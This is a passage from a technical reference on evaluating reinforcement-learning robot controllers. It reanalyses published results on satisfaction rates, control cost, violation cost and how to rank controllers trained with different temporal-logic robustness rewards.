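|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 1 | 6,000 | 16,600 |
| Ant | 8 | 1 | 8,000 | 12,679 |
| Walker | 6 | 1 | 6,000 | 10,744 |
| Humanoid | 17 | 0.4 | 2,720 | 3,144 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1 | 3,000 | 1,698 |
| Swimmer | 2 | 1 | 2,000 | 1,257 |

The control costs for four of the six bodies exceed the limit for a plain sum, and all six far exceed the limit for a mean. A misprint in one table is unlikely to explain this, because Singh and Saha also plot the logarithm of control cost on axes that run from 3 to 10, and the logarithm of a value below 1 would be negative. Unclipped commands are also an unlikely cause, because Singh and Saha trained their controllers with soft actor-critic, which in its standard form keeps the network's outputs within the input limits.

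The HalfCheetah rewards give an independent estimate of the effort. With default settings, the reward for an episode is the distance divided by 0.05, minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared inputs. The controller trained with the classical reward covered 307.66 metres, which is worth 6,153 points, but it scored 5,755. The difference of 398 points implies a sum of squares of about 3,980, a quarter of the printed control cost. Dividing by 6,000 gives a mean squared input of 0.66.

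One formula closely reproduces the printed values. It adds up the squared inputs at each step, squares that sum, and then adds the results over all steps without averaging. The total is roughly 1,000 times the square of the average per-step sum. For the same controller, that is 1,000 × 3.98², or about 15,900. The table shows this calculation for all five HalfCheetah controllers.

| Training reward | Sum of squares implied by the reward | Mean squared input | Reconstructed cost | Printed cost |
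|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 3,982 | 0.66 | 15,856 | 16,127 |
| AGM | 4,095 | 0.68 | 16,767 | 16,600 |
| LSE | 3,868 | 0.64 | 14,965 | 15,311 |
| Softmax | 3,779 | 0.63 | 14,279 | 14,154 |
| SSS | 3,840 | 0.64 | 14,749 | 14,648 |

Every reconstructed value is within 2.3 per cent of the printed one. Three printed values are slightly below the reconstruction, which shouldn't happen because an average of squares can never be smaller than the square of the average. Counting the distance one step too far would be enough to explain this. For Ant, assuming 1 point per step for staying healthy and no penalty for contact forces, the same calculation gives values 4 to 10 per cent below the printed ones for the four controllers that moved.

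The most likely explanation is therefore that the evaluation program left out the square root and both averages. This is an inference that depends on the default reward settings. Singh and Saha have released their source code, so anyone who wants to reuse the figures can check the formula there.

If the inference is right, the printed costs exaggerate differences in effort. The AGM cheetah's printed cost is 17 per cent higher than the Softmax cheetah's, but its sum of squares is only 8 per cent higher. By Singh and Saha's own definition, all five cheetahs would have a control cost between 0.63 and 0.68. The printed costs also cannot be compared with costs from a study that used the published definition.

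Early stopping also affects the printed values if they are totals over steps. The LSE hopper, which fell after about 29 steps, has a printed cost of 43, while the SSS hopper, which ran for about 997, has 1,231. On that reading, the LSE hopper used more effort per step (about 1.5, compared with 1.2 for SSS), even though its total is about 29 times smaller.

### Control cost and violation cost

In safe reinforcement learning, where researchers train a policy to respect constraints, "cost" usually means a count or sum of constraint breaches rather than control cost. This reference calls it violation cost. In the shortened Hopper example, the height fell below the 0.7 limit at one step, to 0.66. The violation cost, which doesn't depend on the torques, is 1 if the tester counts steps below the limit and 0.04 if the tester adds up how far the height fell below it.

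Violation cost can rise as control cost falls. A hopper with its motors switched off has a control cost of zero, but it collapses and breaks the height limit at every remaining step. A hopper that stays upright by making strong corrections may have a high control cost and a violation cost of zero.

An average violation cost does not determine the satisfaction rate. An average of 1 breach per episode over 100 episodes could mean that every episode had one breach, which gives a safety satisfaction rate of 0 per cent, or that a single episode had all 100, which gives a rate of 99 per cent.

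A column headed "cost" is ambiguous without a formula, because the word has further meanings. In optimal control, "cost" often refers to the whole objective J, including deviations from the target. Singh and Saha use "cost function" for the expected robustness that their training maximises, so a higher "cost" is better in their work.

Designers can also turn effort into a constraint. If a torque must stay below 0.8, each time step above that limit adds 1 to the violation cost. A torque of 0.79 adds nothing to the violation cost, but it still adds to the control cost, as any nonzero torque does.

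## Reading satisfaction, performance and control cost together

A controller can have a perfect satisfaction rate or a very low control cost and still be useless. Singh and Saha report satisfaction, performance and control cost side by side for 30 controllers, so their results contain clear examples of this.

### Five rewards on six bodies

Singh and Saha presented the study at the AAAI conference in 2023 and extended it in the 2025 journal version. To find out which rule for computing robustness makes the best training reward, they trained a controller for every combination of six bodies and five rules: classical, AGM, LSE, softmax and their own, SSS. They used soft actor-critic, a training algorithm in which one network chooses the inputs and another learns to predict the reward that will follow. They replaced the simulator's reward with the robustness of the latest stretch of the trajectory,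 computed at every step. Most other settings came from Stable-Baselines3, a public library of reinforcement learning programs. Each row of the results appears to describe a single training run.

They tested each controller on 100 evaluation seeds and measured control cost, distance covered, MoS (the robustness of the whole formula, averaged over the steps), SAT (whether the safety part held at every step) and the simulator's default reward. They prefer a controller with a low control cost and high values on the other four metrics. The table gives the means for three bodies. The walker is similar to Hopper but has two legs, and the swimmer is a chain of three segments in a pool. The control costs are probably not on the scale that Singh and Saha define, but a reader can still compare controllers for the same body if the episodes have the same length.

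| Body | Training reward | Control cost | Distance (m) | MoS | SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | Classical | 626 | −1.59 | 0.37 | 100/100 |
| Swimmer | AGM | 87 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 100/100 |
| Swimmer | LSE | 56 | 0.25 | −0.06 | 100/100 |
| Swimmer | Softmax | 574 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 3/100 |
| Swimmer | SSS | 1,257 | 7.18 | 0.37 | 99/100 |
| Hopper | Classical | 1,698 | 12.08 | 0.68 | 99/100 |
| Hopper | AGM | 929 | 12.72 | 0.58 | 0/100 |
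| Hopper | LSE | 43 | 0.02 | −0.26 | 0/100 |
| Hopper | Softmax | 1,572 | 13.99 | 0.69 | 100/100 |
| Hopper | SSS | 1,231 | 17.25 | 0.69 | 100/100 |
| Walker | Classical | 5,615 | 8.56 | 0.71 | 99/100 |
| Walker | AGM | 77 | −0.07 | −0.37 | 0/100 |
| Walker | LSE | 368 | −0.08 | −0.14 | 0/100 |
| Walker | Softmax | 10,360 | −4.53 | 0.33 | 94/100 |
| Walker | SSS | 10,744 | 18.71 | 0.59 | 100/100 |

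Singh and Saha conclude that SSS outperforms the other rules on these metrics. It produced the greatest distance and the highest default reward on all six bodies, but these are largely the same result, because the default reward includes the forward speed at every step. SSS never had the lowest control cost, and it had the highest on the ant, the walker and the swimmer. Its MoS was the highest, or tied for the highest, on three bodies. Singh and Saha name only the ant and the humanoid as exceptions, although the classical walker also has a higher MoS than the SSS walker (0.71 compared with 0.59).

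### Safe controllers that hardly move

The swimmer's safety part requires three angles of the body to stay between −1 and 1 radian. The LSE swimmer met this requirement in all 100 episodes at a control cost of 56, while the SSS swimmer met it in 99 at a cost of 1,257. The one-episode difference is too small to show that either is safer. Safety and control cost alone would favour the LSE swimmer, whose control cost was 22 times lower, even though it covered only 0.25 metres, compared with 7.18 for SSS. The ratio of reward to distance implies steps of 0.04 seconds, so an episode lasts 40 seconds. The SSS swimmer therefore averaged 0.18 metres per second and the LSE swimmer less than 0.01.

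Singh and Saha explain that a low control cost often means the controller is not producing the inputs needed for movement. They add that the swimmer can easily stay within its safety limits if it doesn't swim far. The softmax swimmer's control cost was ten times the LSE swimmer's, but it moved in a U shape, finished 0.05 metres from its start and stayed within the limits in only 3 episodes.

The classical swimmer drifted backwards by 1.59 metres, but its MoS of 0.37 equals that of the SSS swimmer. The speed requirement included in MoS is met if the speed exceeds 0.1 at only one moment in the next 15 steps. The robustness of the whole formula cannot exceed that of its speed clause, so a mean of 0.37 implies that the highest speed in each window averaged at least 0.47 metres per second. The swimmer must have rocked back and forth, with a forward surge in most windows and no overall progress.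 A clause about net displacement, such as "at least 0.06 metres further forward after 15 steps", would have detected the lack of progress.

A controller that barely moves can also earn a high default reward. The LSE humanoid was safe in every episode but covered only 2.25 metres, compared with 26.79 for SSS. The LSE humanoid's default reward was still 5,060, 72 per cent of the SSS humanoid's 7,055. With the simulator's default settings, a humanoid earns 5 points per step for staying upright, or 5,000 in a full episode.

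It is doubtful that the LSE ant is another idle but safe controller, despite its SAT of 100/100, distance of 0.32 metres and control cost of 220, because its default reward is −11.70. A full episode would have earned 1,000 points for staying healthy, and cancelling them through the effort penalty would take a sum of squared inputs of about 2,000, far more than the printed cost implies. The episodes probably ended early. But Singh and Saha use the simulator's own height limits as the safety part of the ant's specification, so an early stop should have counted as a violation.

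Some training methods tend to produce idle controllers when the constraint is strict. In one task in *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025), a simulated hopping robot had to move forward without ever exceeding a speed limit. The C-TRPO method never noticeably broke the limit but earned a reward of only 4.2, while the related method CPO (constrained policy optimisation) was just as safe and earned 880.

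CPO itself made robots overcautious on other tasks, which Wagner and colleagues attribute to its recovery step. When no nearby policy satisfies the constraint, CPO updates the policy only to reduce violations, regardless of reward. In their two-state example, the robot can earn a reward only by entering the second state, where one action is safe and the other may cause a violation. The best policy is to enter and take the safe action. But making the robot enter less often reduces violations fastest, so the probability of entering never rises above its starting value, and the robot becomes safe without learning the safe action.

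### A hopper that falls and a walker that goes backwards

The AGM hopper fell in every episode, even though its average margin was 0.58. While it stayed up, it was faster than the SSS hopper, at about 2.6 metres per second compared with 2.2. It also travelled farther on average, at 12.72 metres, than the classical hopper, which was safe in 99 episodes, so neither the average margin nor the average distance reveals the falls.

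The softmax walker had a control cost of 10,360 and moved 4.53 metres backwards, while the SSS walker had a 4 per cent higher cost and moved 18.71 metres forwards. The softmax walker has a positive MoS and a SAT of 94/100 because the safety part of its specification limits only height and angle. A reader who missed the sign of the distance could mistake it for a reasonably safe walker with an energetic gait.

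### How much credit the reward rule deserves

SSS had a tuning advantage in the comparison. Singh and Saha took β = 1 for LSE and ν = 3 for softmax from earlier papers, but chose μ = 0.3 and η = 300 for SSS after running experiments on Hopper. The parameter η controls how closely the rule approximates the gap between the best and worst margins. The journal version plots distance and control cost for all six bodies over a range of both settings. The chosen values generally give the greatest distance, the metric on which SSS has its clearest advantage.

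The setting for LSE may explain some of its idle controllers. With β = 1, a motionless cheetah already receives a positive value, so the reward does little to discourage standing still. A larger β might have produced a different result. The comparison therefore supports conclusions about the five rules at these particular settings more than about the rules in general. It also includes no controller trained on the simulator's default reward, so it can't show whether training on a specification improved on the usual method.

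Singh and Saha also claim more in the text of the journal version than their table supports. Discussing the training curves, they write that only SSS produced a useful controller for Hopper, Swimmer and Humanoid. This is plausible for Swimmer, but the softmax controller for Hopper was safe in all 100 episodes and covered 13.99 metres, and the AGM controller for Humanoid was safe in all 100 and covered 18.43 metres. They don't state a minimum distance that a controller must cover to count as useful.

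### Failures that make a controller look cheap

When control cost is summed over each episode and failed episodes stop early, a controller can lower its average cost by failing more often. Suppose a satisfied episode costs 10 and a failed one stops early at a cost of 2. If controller A satisfies the specification in 95 of 100 episodes and controller B in 60, A's average cost is 9.6 and B's is 6.8.

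| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied episodes | 95 | 60 |
| Total cost | 95 × 10 + 5 × 2 = 960 | 60 × 10 + 40 × 2 = 680 |
| Mean cost per episode | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| Mean cost of the satisfied episodes | 10 | 10 |
| Total cost per satisfied episode | 10.1 | 11.3 |

B's mean control cost is 29 per cent lower, even though B is no more efficient. Every satisfied episode has the same cost under both controllers, and B's total cost divided by its number of satisfied episodes is higher.

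The hoppers show the same effect. The AGM hopper's cost of 929 is 41 per cent below the softmax hopper's 1,572, but the AGM hopper lasted about 607 steps and the softmax hopper about 998, so their costs per step are 1.53 and 1.58. The AGM hopper's total is lower almost entirely because it fell sooner. The hopper with the lowest cost in Singh and Saha's study, 11.90, came from an experiment in which the liveness clause set a minimum distance of 1 metre instead of a minimum speed. It was safe in 0 of 100 episodes, and its default reward implies that it lasted only five or six steps.

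That hopper also shows how much the treatment of early stops can affect results. Even in free fall, a torso drops only about 1 centimetre in six steps, so it can't have sunk from 1.25 metres to the 0.7-metre limit. The evaluation program probably counted the simulator's early stop as a violation of the specification's safety part.

Averaging cost over satisfied episodes only, called cost conditional on satisfaction, stops failed episodes from lowering the average but introduces a selection problem. Suppose half the starts are easy and cost 8, and the other half are hard and cost 14. A controller that succeeds from all of them has a conditional cost of 11, while one that succeeds only from the easy starts has a conditional cost of 8, even though the two have the same cost on easy starts. If the tester runs both controllers on the same evaluation seeds, they can compare cost on the episodes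 that both satisfied, which in this example is 8 for each controller.

Total cost per satisfied episode includes the cost of failed episodes. It equals c + f(1 − p)/p, where p is the satisfaction rate, c the mean cost of a satisfied episode and f the mean cost of a failed one. It is useful when a failed attempt does no damage and the robot can try again, but it cannot replace the satisfaction rate. If B's satisfied episodes had a mean cost of 8 instead of 10, its total per satisfied episode would fall to 9.3, below A's 10.1, although B would still fail 40 times in 100. If a failure breaks a robot, the 2 units of motor effort counted for that episode greatly understate the harm.

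Wagner and colleagues handle the same problem for rewards. Their "safe reward" averages the return over all episodes but counts an episode with any violation as 0. On the navigation task Point Goal, the method CUP had the highest ordinary reward, 7.2, but completed only 15 per cent of its episodes without a violation, and its safe reward was 0.95. Their own method, SB-TRPO, had an ordinary reward of 2.4 but a higher safe reward of 1.6.

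Scoring failures as zero works only if zero is a bad score. C-TRPO's ordinary reward on the same task was −2.5, because a robot loses points when it moves away from the goal. A violation by such a robot typically replaces a negative score with zero, which raises the average. The rule would be even worse for control cost, where zero is the best possible value.

### One joint criterion

The simplest way to stop an idle controller from passing is to require safety and performance in the same episode. Tayal and Nambi (2026) did this in *ShieldVLA* for vision-language-action models, which steer robots using camera images and written instructions. They count an episode as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without any safety violations. They also report the mean violation cost per episode.

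On an indoor navigation task in which the robot chooses from 20 fixed actions, an earlier method called VisionCBF had the lowest violation cost, 1.22, compared with 1.44 for ShieldVLA. But its joint success rate was 24 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for ShieldVLA. Someone who looked only at violation cost would have chosen VisionCBF despite its much lower success rate.

A tester has to combine the verdicts episode by episode, because the separate rates don't determine the joint rate. If a robot is safe in 80 per cent of episodes and reaches the goal in 80 per cent, the share in which it does both can be anything from 60 to 80 per cent. It is 80 if the unsafe episodes are also the ones in which the robot misses the goal, and 60 if the two kinds of failure never coincide.

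A joint rate also doesn't show how the robot failed. A success rate of 60 per cent could mean that the robot stood still in the other 40 per cent of episodes, or that it reached the goal after hitting something. Tayal and Nambi's second metric, violation cost, helps here. Successful episodes have no violations by definition, so all the violation cost comes from the failed ones. Dividing ShieldVLA's violation cost of 1.44 by its failure rate of 32 per cent gives 4.5 per failed episode. For SafeVLA, which penalises violations during training, the figures are 1.82 and 41 per cent, which give 4.4. ShieldVLA failed less often on this task, but its violation cost per failed episode was about the same.

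The joint rate and the violation cost can also favour different controllers. Tayal and Nambi trained one version of ShieldVLA with graded danger ratings and another with a simple collision signal. On a wheeled robot with continuous inputs, the version trained with ratings had a joint success rate of 54 per cent and a violation cost of 6.90, while the version trained with the collision signal had 31 per cent and 2.80. The first version completes more tasks safely, but its failed episodes have an average violation cost of 15, compared with about 4 for the second. If violations differ in severity, readers need both the joint rate and the violation cost to compare controllers.

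### A satisfaction threshold, then the lowest cost

Another approach is to set a minimum satisfaction rate and choose the controller with the lowest control cost that reaches it. This makes sense when exceeding the required safety has little value and energy is scarce. But if the only minimum is for safety, idle controllers can qualify. With a minimum SAT of 95/100, this approach would select the swimmer's LSE controller, which barely moves.

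The rule therefore also needs a minimum for performance. Each of Singh and Saha's formulas specifies a speed, so one option is to require a controller to cover at least the distance it would travel at that speed over a full episode. The table shows which controllers have the lowest control cost among those that meet this minimum distance and have a SAT of at least 95/100. The half-cheetah has no safety part, so only the distance minimum applies to it.

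| Body | Minimum distance (m) | Cheapest controller that qualifies | Its cost and distance | SSS cost and distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | Softmax | 14,154; 471 m | 14,648; 542 m |
| Hopper | 4 | SSS | 1,231; 17.25 m | 1,231; 17.25 m |
| Ant | 10 | AGM | 9,090; 40 m | 12,679; 85 m |
| Walker | 4 | Classical | 5,615; 8.56 m | 10,744; 18.71 m |
| Swimmer | 4 | SSS | 1,257; 7.18 m | 1,257; 7.18 m |
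| Humanoid | 7.5 | Softmax | 2,314; 7.94 m | 2,902; 26.79 m |

SSS ranks first on all six bodies when controllers are ranked by distance, but on only two when adequate controllers are ranked by control cost. The first ranking suits a designer who wants the fastest possible robot, and the second suits one with a small battery and a modest speed requirement.

The result also depends on where the designer puts the threshold. The softmax humanoid clears the 7.5-metre minimum distance by only 0.44 metres, so SSS would win if the minimum were 8 metres. Designers can avoid choosing a threshold that suits a favourite controller by fixing it before they see the results.

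### Pareto dominance and trade-off curves

Pareto dominance compares controllers without thresholds or weights. One controller dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Tayal and Nambi use a stricter version that requires an improvement on both of their metrics. The SSS hopper dominates the classical and softmax hoppers on SAT, distance and control cost, because it went further at a lower control cost and its SAT was at least as high.

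It does not dominate the two hoppers that fell in every episode, since both have a lower control cost. No controller dominates the LSE swimmer either, because no other swimmer has a lower control cost. Dominance can remove controllers that are worse on every measure, but it never removes the one with the lowest control cost, even if that controller does nothing. Idle and failed controllers therefore have to be screened out first, for example with a joint criterion.

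Removing dominated methods also often leaves many candidates. Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten existing methods and shaded the dominated results in their table. They trained each method five times and measured safety and reward over the latest 50 training episodes. On Point Goal, six of the eleven methods are undominated. The table's last column shows which minimum safety probability each of the six would need to rank first on safe reward.

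| Method | Safety probability | Safe reward | Wins if the minimum safety probability is |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 0.34 | 2.2 | 0.34 or lower |
| SB-TRPO | 0.68 | 1.6 | 0.35 to 0.68 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.69 to 0.79 |
| RCPO | 0.85 | −0.01 | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| CPO | 0.86 | −1.3 | 0.86 |
| C-TRPO | 0.88 | −2.2 | 0.87 or 0.88 |

Wagner and colleagues set the minimum at 0.50, so SB-TRPO has the best safe reward. That minimum is lenient for a study of constraints that a robot must never break, and SB-TRPO violated them in about a third of its episodes on this task. The more cautious methods are not good alternatives, because their robots earned almost no reward or lost points. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that no method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks and recommend additional safeguards for real use.

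A dominance check counts any difference, even one much smaller than the variation between training runs. On the hopper task with a speed limit, CPO and SB-TRPO both have a safety probability of 1.0, and their safe rewards are 880 and 860, so CPO dominates SB-TRPO on these two metrics. But the standard deviations of those rewards across training runs are 182 and 378, so a gap of 20 is almost no evidence about which method is better.

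A trade-off curve shows more than a single point per method. In SB-TRPO, each update must achieve at least a fraction β of the largest reduction in violations possible without changing the policy too much, and it can use the remaining freedom to increase reward. With β = 1, the method reduces to CPO. Wagner and colleagues varied β from 0.6 to 0.9 and found that higher values gave more safety and less reward, along a nearly straight line. The rival methods mostly fell below this line.

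Wagner and colleagues did not produce such a curve for the competing methods. They ran them with a permitted violation cost of 0, and then tried a limit of 15 in a separate experiment. The higher limit reduced safety and added little reward on the easier tasks, while rewards rose modestly on the harder ones. This suggests that a looser limit would not have let the competing methods catch up, but two settings are too few to show how reward trades off against safety. A fairer comparison would vary the main safety setting of every method and compare rewards at the same safety level.

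Singh and Saha varied the minimum distance in the Hopper formula, which gives a few points on a curve for control cost. They trained one controller with a minimum of 0.1 metres and another with 0.5, and both were safe in all 100 episodes. The first covered 15.91 metres at a control cost of 1,141 and the second 20.67 metres at 1,519, so neither is better on both measures. The controller with the stricter requirement went farther at almost the same cost per metre, 74 compared with 72. The next minimum they tried, 1 metre, produced the hopper that failed within six steps, so the curve ends abruptly somewhere between 0.5 and 1 metre.

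Longer training can move a controller along the curve between performance and control cost, or beyond it. The SSS swimmer covered 12.63 metres at a control cost of 2,076 after 1.5 million training steps, and 12.69 metres at a cost of 1,863 after 2 million. Both were safe in 99 episodes, so the later swimmer was as safe, went slightly farther and had a lower control cost. The swimmer in the main results, which trained for only 1 million steps, covered 7.18 metres at a cost of 1,257. The two longer-trained swimmers went farther but had higher control costs, so neither is clearly better than it.

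### Weighted sums

A weighted sum turns all the metrics into one score, such as

score = a × distance − b × control cost + c × satisfaction rate

Combining the measures into one weighted score always produces a ranking, but the ranking depends on the weights. The SSS swimmer covered 6.93 metres more than the LSE swimmer, and its control cost was 1,201 units higher. If the two are treated as equally safe, SSS scores higher only when one metre is worth more than 173 units of control cost. Reporting this break-even value is more informative than reporting a winner for one choice of weights, because readers can compare it with the value they place on a metre.

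The simulator's default reward is also a weighted sum, and it gives little weight to a late fall. The AGM hopper fell in every episode and earned 2,197 points. The classical hopper was safe in 99 out of 100 episodes and earned 2,505, so the AGM hopper's score was only 12 per cent lower. In such a score, a large enough distance can make up for any number of falls unless the designer gives safety a very large weight.

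Weighted sums can also rule out reasonable compromises. Suppose three controllers have safety rates of 100, 80 and 60 per cent and rewards of 0, 4 and 10. None dominates another, but the middle controller lies below the straight line between the other two, where a safety rate of 80 per cent would correspond to a reward of 5. One of the two extremes therefore scores higher whatever weights the designer chooses. If the trade-off is an exactly straight line, a small change in the weights can move the best score from one end to the other. SB-TRPO's trade-off is nearly straight, so a designer who wants a point in the middle should choose a safety level directly.

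### Putting safety first

Ranking objectives in a strict order prevents good performance from compensating for poor safety. *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic, 2021) proposes an algorithm that does this. It first maximises the probability of staying safe. Among the policies that achieve this, it maximises the probability of completing a task written in linear temporal logic. Among the policies that remain, it maximises a reward for the quality of control.

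A single formula that joins safety and the task with "and" counts both kinds of failure equally. Suppose a robot that crosses a narrow bridge reaches its goal on time in 90 per cent of episodes and falls in the other 10 per cent. If it takes a detour instead, it never falls, but it arrives on time in only 85 per cent of episodes and late in the rest. The bridge has the higher joint satisfaction rate, but a ranking that puts safety first favours the detour, as most owners of the robot probably would.

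The strict order has the opposite weakness when every useful movement carries some risk. In the swimmers' test results, it would rank the three controllers with 100 safe episodes above SSS, which had 99. The AGM swimmer would come first, having covered 0.78 metres in 40 seconds, even though SSS swam nine times as far.

A tolerance solves this by letting the designer treat all controllers above a required safety rate as equally safe, compare them on performance, and use control cost to decide between those that perform about equally well. With a required rate of 95 per cent, this method picks the SSS swimmer and still rejects the softmax swimmer and every hopper that fell. The right tolerance depends on how much harm a violation does. One bent joint in 100 episodes may be acceptable in a simulated pool, but one collision in 100 would not be for a robot working beside people.

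## Which conditions a satisfaction rate covers

A satisfaction rate applies only to the formula and the test distribution behind it. If the test conditions fall into m groups, the satisfaction probability is a weighted average:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

Here wⱼ is the share of episodes from group j, and pⱼ is the satisfaction probability within that group. Suppose a robot arm reaches 95 per cent of near targets and 30 per cent of far ones. If 90 per cent of the test targets are near, p is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885. If only half are near, p is 0.625, even though the arm and its controller are the same.

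### One arm, three success rates

Deniz, Parsons and Auat Cheein (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for the left arm of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, as a first step towards picking apples. They didn't use temporal logic, but their success criterion is easy to write as an STL formula:

◇₀₋₃₀₀ (d < 4 cm ∧ θ < 8.6°)

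Here d is the hand's distance from the target position and θ is the error in its orientation. The hand has 300 steps (3 seconds) to come within both limits at the same step. The episode ends as soon as this happens, so the hand doesn't have to stay there. The table shows four tests of the same trained network.

| Simulation | Targets | Gain | Episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic | All joint angles | not applicable | 1,000 | 69.9% |
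| Full dynamics | All joint angles | 400 | 200 | 46% |
| Full dynamics | All joint angles | 50 | 100 | 44% |
| Full dynamics | Reachable apple-picking area | 50 | 20 | 95% |

The network was trained in the kinematic simulation, where every joint moves at exactly the commanded speed. Some of these movements would need a shoulder torque of 199 newton-metres. The full simulation limits the shoulder motors to 25 newton-metres and adds a low-level controller that converts the network's commands into torques. The gain in the table sets how strongly that controller pulls each joint towards its commanded position. The same network had a success rate of 71 per cent in the kinematic simulation on the 200 targets used for the 46 per cent figure.

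The gain changed from 400 to 50 along with the targets, so the rise from 46 to 95 per cent is not due to the targets alone. Comparing 44 with 95 per cent is fairer, because both results used a gain of 50. But the damping setting may still have differed, since Deniz and colleagues' rule for the first test implies 2.5, and they used 1.5 for the second. Control cost also depends on these settings. Across four gains from 30 to 400, the success rate rose from 42 to 56 per cent, while the mean energy per episode rose from 231 to 1,025 joules.

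The network's success rate fell from 71 per cent in the kinematic simulation to 46 per cent on the same targets, and this drop must come mainly from the dynamics. Deniz and colleagues instead attribute much of the low success rate to targets that the arm cannot reach. They picked 80 random points in a box around the apple-picking area and found that the hand could get within 2 centimetres of only 24 of them, so they restricted the targets to reachable points at least 10 centimetres in front of the torso. This restriction is sensible for a robot that can choose which apples to pick, but unreachable targets cannot explain the 46 per cent. For that test, the program appears to have drawn random joint angles and calculated where they would put the hand, which makes every target reachable.

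The restricted targets also seem to have required smaller movements, which probably made them easier. The arm starts near the middle of its range, and in 30 trials on the real robot with targets from the restricted area, the joints were on average only 16 per cent of the way from the middle of their range to its limit. For targets with uniformly random joint angles, the average is 50 per cent.

All 30 real trials ended within both tolerances, but the testers had replaced any target the hand could not get within 2 centimetres of. If apples were spread evenly through the box, the success rate would be closer to 30 per cent than to 95, because most would be out of reach. To know which rate applies, a buyer needs to know whether the robot can skip the unreachable apples.

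### Familiar and unfamiliar formulas

The formula can change while the controller stays the same. Guo and colleagues built SpecRLBench, a benchmark with 19 environment variants, to test controllers that receive the formula as an input and should be able to follow new formulas without further training. They used the benchmark to compare five methods, generally with five seeds and 100 trajectories per seed.

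In the zone environment, a robot must visit coloured regions in a given order while avoiding others. The positions of the regions are random in each episode. The table compares formulas from the training distribution with formulas that the controllers were not trained on. "Other" is the share still undecided at the step limit. The last column shows the estimated effect of longer formulas alone on the success rate.

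| Method | Familiar: success / violation / other | Unseen: success / violation / other | Unseen success expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.58 / 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.04 / 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.35 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.85 / 0.09 / 0.06 | 0.63 / 0.11 / 0.26 | 0.73 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.92 / 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.69 / 0.15 / 0.16 | 0.85 |
| DeepLTL | 0.84 / 0.09 / 0.07 | 0.71 / 0.13 / 0.16 | 0.71 |
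| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.96 / 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.96 |

DeepLTL's success rate fell from 0.84 on familiar formulas to 0.71 on unseen ones. Violations account for 4 of the 13 percentage points lost, and episodes that ran out of time account for the other 9. The unseen formulas were also longer, requiring five visits to regions instead of two or three, so their length may explain some or all of the drop.

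To separate the effects of length and novelty, we can assume that a controller completes each visit with the same probability q. For DeepLTL, q = 0.935 gives the observed rate of 0.84 on the familiar formulas. Five visits then give 0.935⁵ = 0.71, the observed rate on the unseen formulas, so length alone could explain the drop. It could also explain GenZ-LTL's small drop. The other three methods did worse than this estimate, so something else, such as novelty, probably hurt them too. The estimate is crude, and DeepLTL's rate on unseen formulas had a standard deviation of 0.10 across seeds, so the exact match is partly luck. A cleaner test would use unseen formulas with the same number of visits as the familiar ones.

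The step limit also affects these rates. DeepLTL's successful episodes took an average of 273 steps with familiar formulas and 565 with unseen ones, out of a maximum of 1,000. With more steps, some of the 16 per cent of episodes in the "other" column might have succeeded, so the rate for unseen formulas could have been anywhere from 0.71 to 0.87.

More time also gives a robot more chances to break a safety clause. On zone tasks that never end, such as visiting two regions repeatedly, DeepLTL violated the formula in about a third of episodes, compared with 9 per cent on the familiar tasks that can finish. The length of these episodes is unclear. Guo and colleagues give a maximum of 1,000 steps for the zone environment, but on one endless task they report an average of more than 7,000 visits to accepting states. If each step counts as at most one visit, those episodes must have been much longer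 than the stated maximum.

Success rates also fell and violations rose when Guo and colleagues used a four-legged robot instead of a simple one, replaced distance sensors with camera images, or let the zones move. In tests with several robots, they did not consider collisions between robots, so a robot could drive through another and still satisfy the formula.

### Thresholds and time windows

Small changes to a formula can also have large effects. In *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020) divided the range of possible starting conditions into regions and labelled each one safe, unsafe or unknown. In one example, a trained controller keeps a car in its lane. They labelled the entire range safe under a formula that requires the heading error to stay within 0.4 radians for 15 seconds, but only 77 per cent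 of it safe under a formula that requires the car to be within 0.025 of the centre line from second 2 to second 15.

Changing only the threshold had a larger effect in a simulated diabetes patient who eats two meals a day. Lowering the upper limit for blood glucose from 17 to 15 reduced the safe share of the range of meal times and sizes from 100 to 45 per cent.

These percentages are shares of a range of conditions, so they correspond to a satisfaction rate only if the test distribution is uniform over that range. Even then the match is approximate, because a region counts as "safe" if the formula holds with at least 95 per cent probability within it. With four meals a day and a limit of 17, Fan and colleagues labelled the whole range safe, although direct sampling found violations in 4.7 per cent of it.

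A tester can often calculate the effect of a new threshold from saved logs. The table uses ten made-up Hopper episodes. The hopper's lowest heights in these episodes are 1.01, 0.98, 0.92, 0.89, 0.85, 0.82, 0.78, 0.76, 0.73 and 0.66 metres. It first exceeds 0.5 metres per second at steps 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16, 19 and 24.

| Height must stay above | Episodes that satisfy this | Speed must exceed 0.5 by step | Episodes that satisfy this |
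|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 m | 9 of 10 | 25 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.75 m | 8 of 10 | 20 | 9 of 10 |
| 0.80 m | 6 of 10 | 15 | 7 of 10 |
| 0.90 m | 3 of 10 | 10 | 3 of 10 |

On a fixed set of complete logs, raising the minimum height, setting an earlier deadline or lengthening an "always" window can never increase the number of satisfied episodes. The rate falls faster when more episodes only narrowly satisfy the specification. If most hoppers came within a few centimetres of the minimum height, a small change to that minimum would alter many verdicts.

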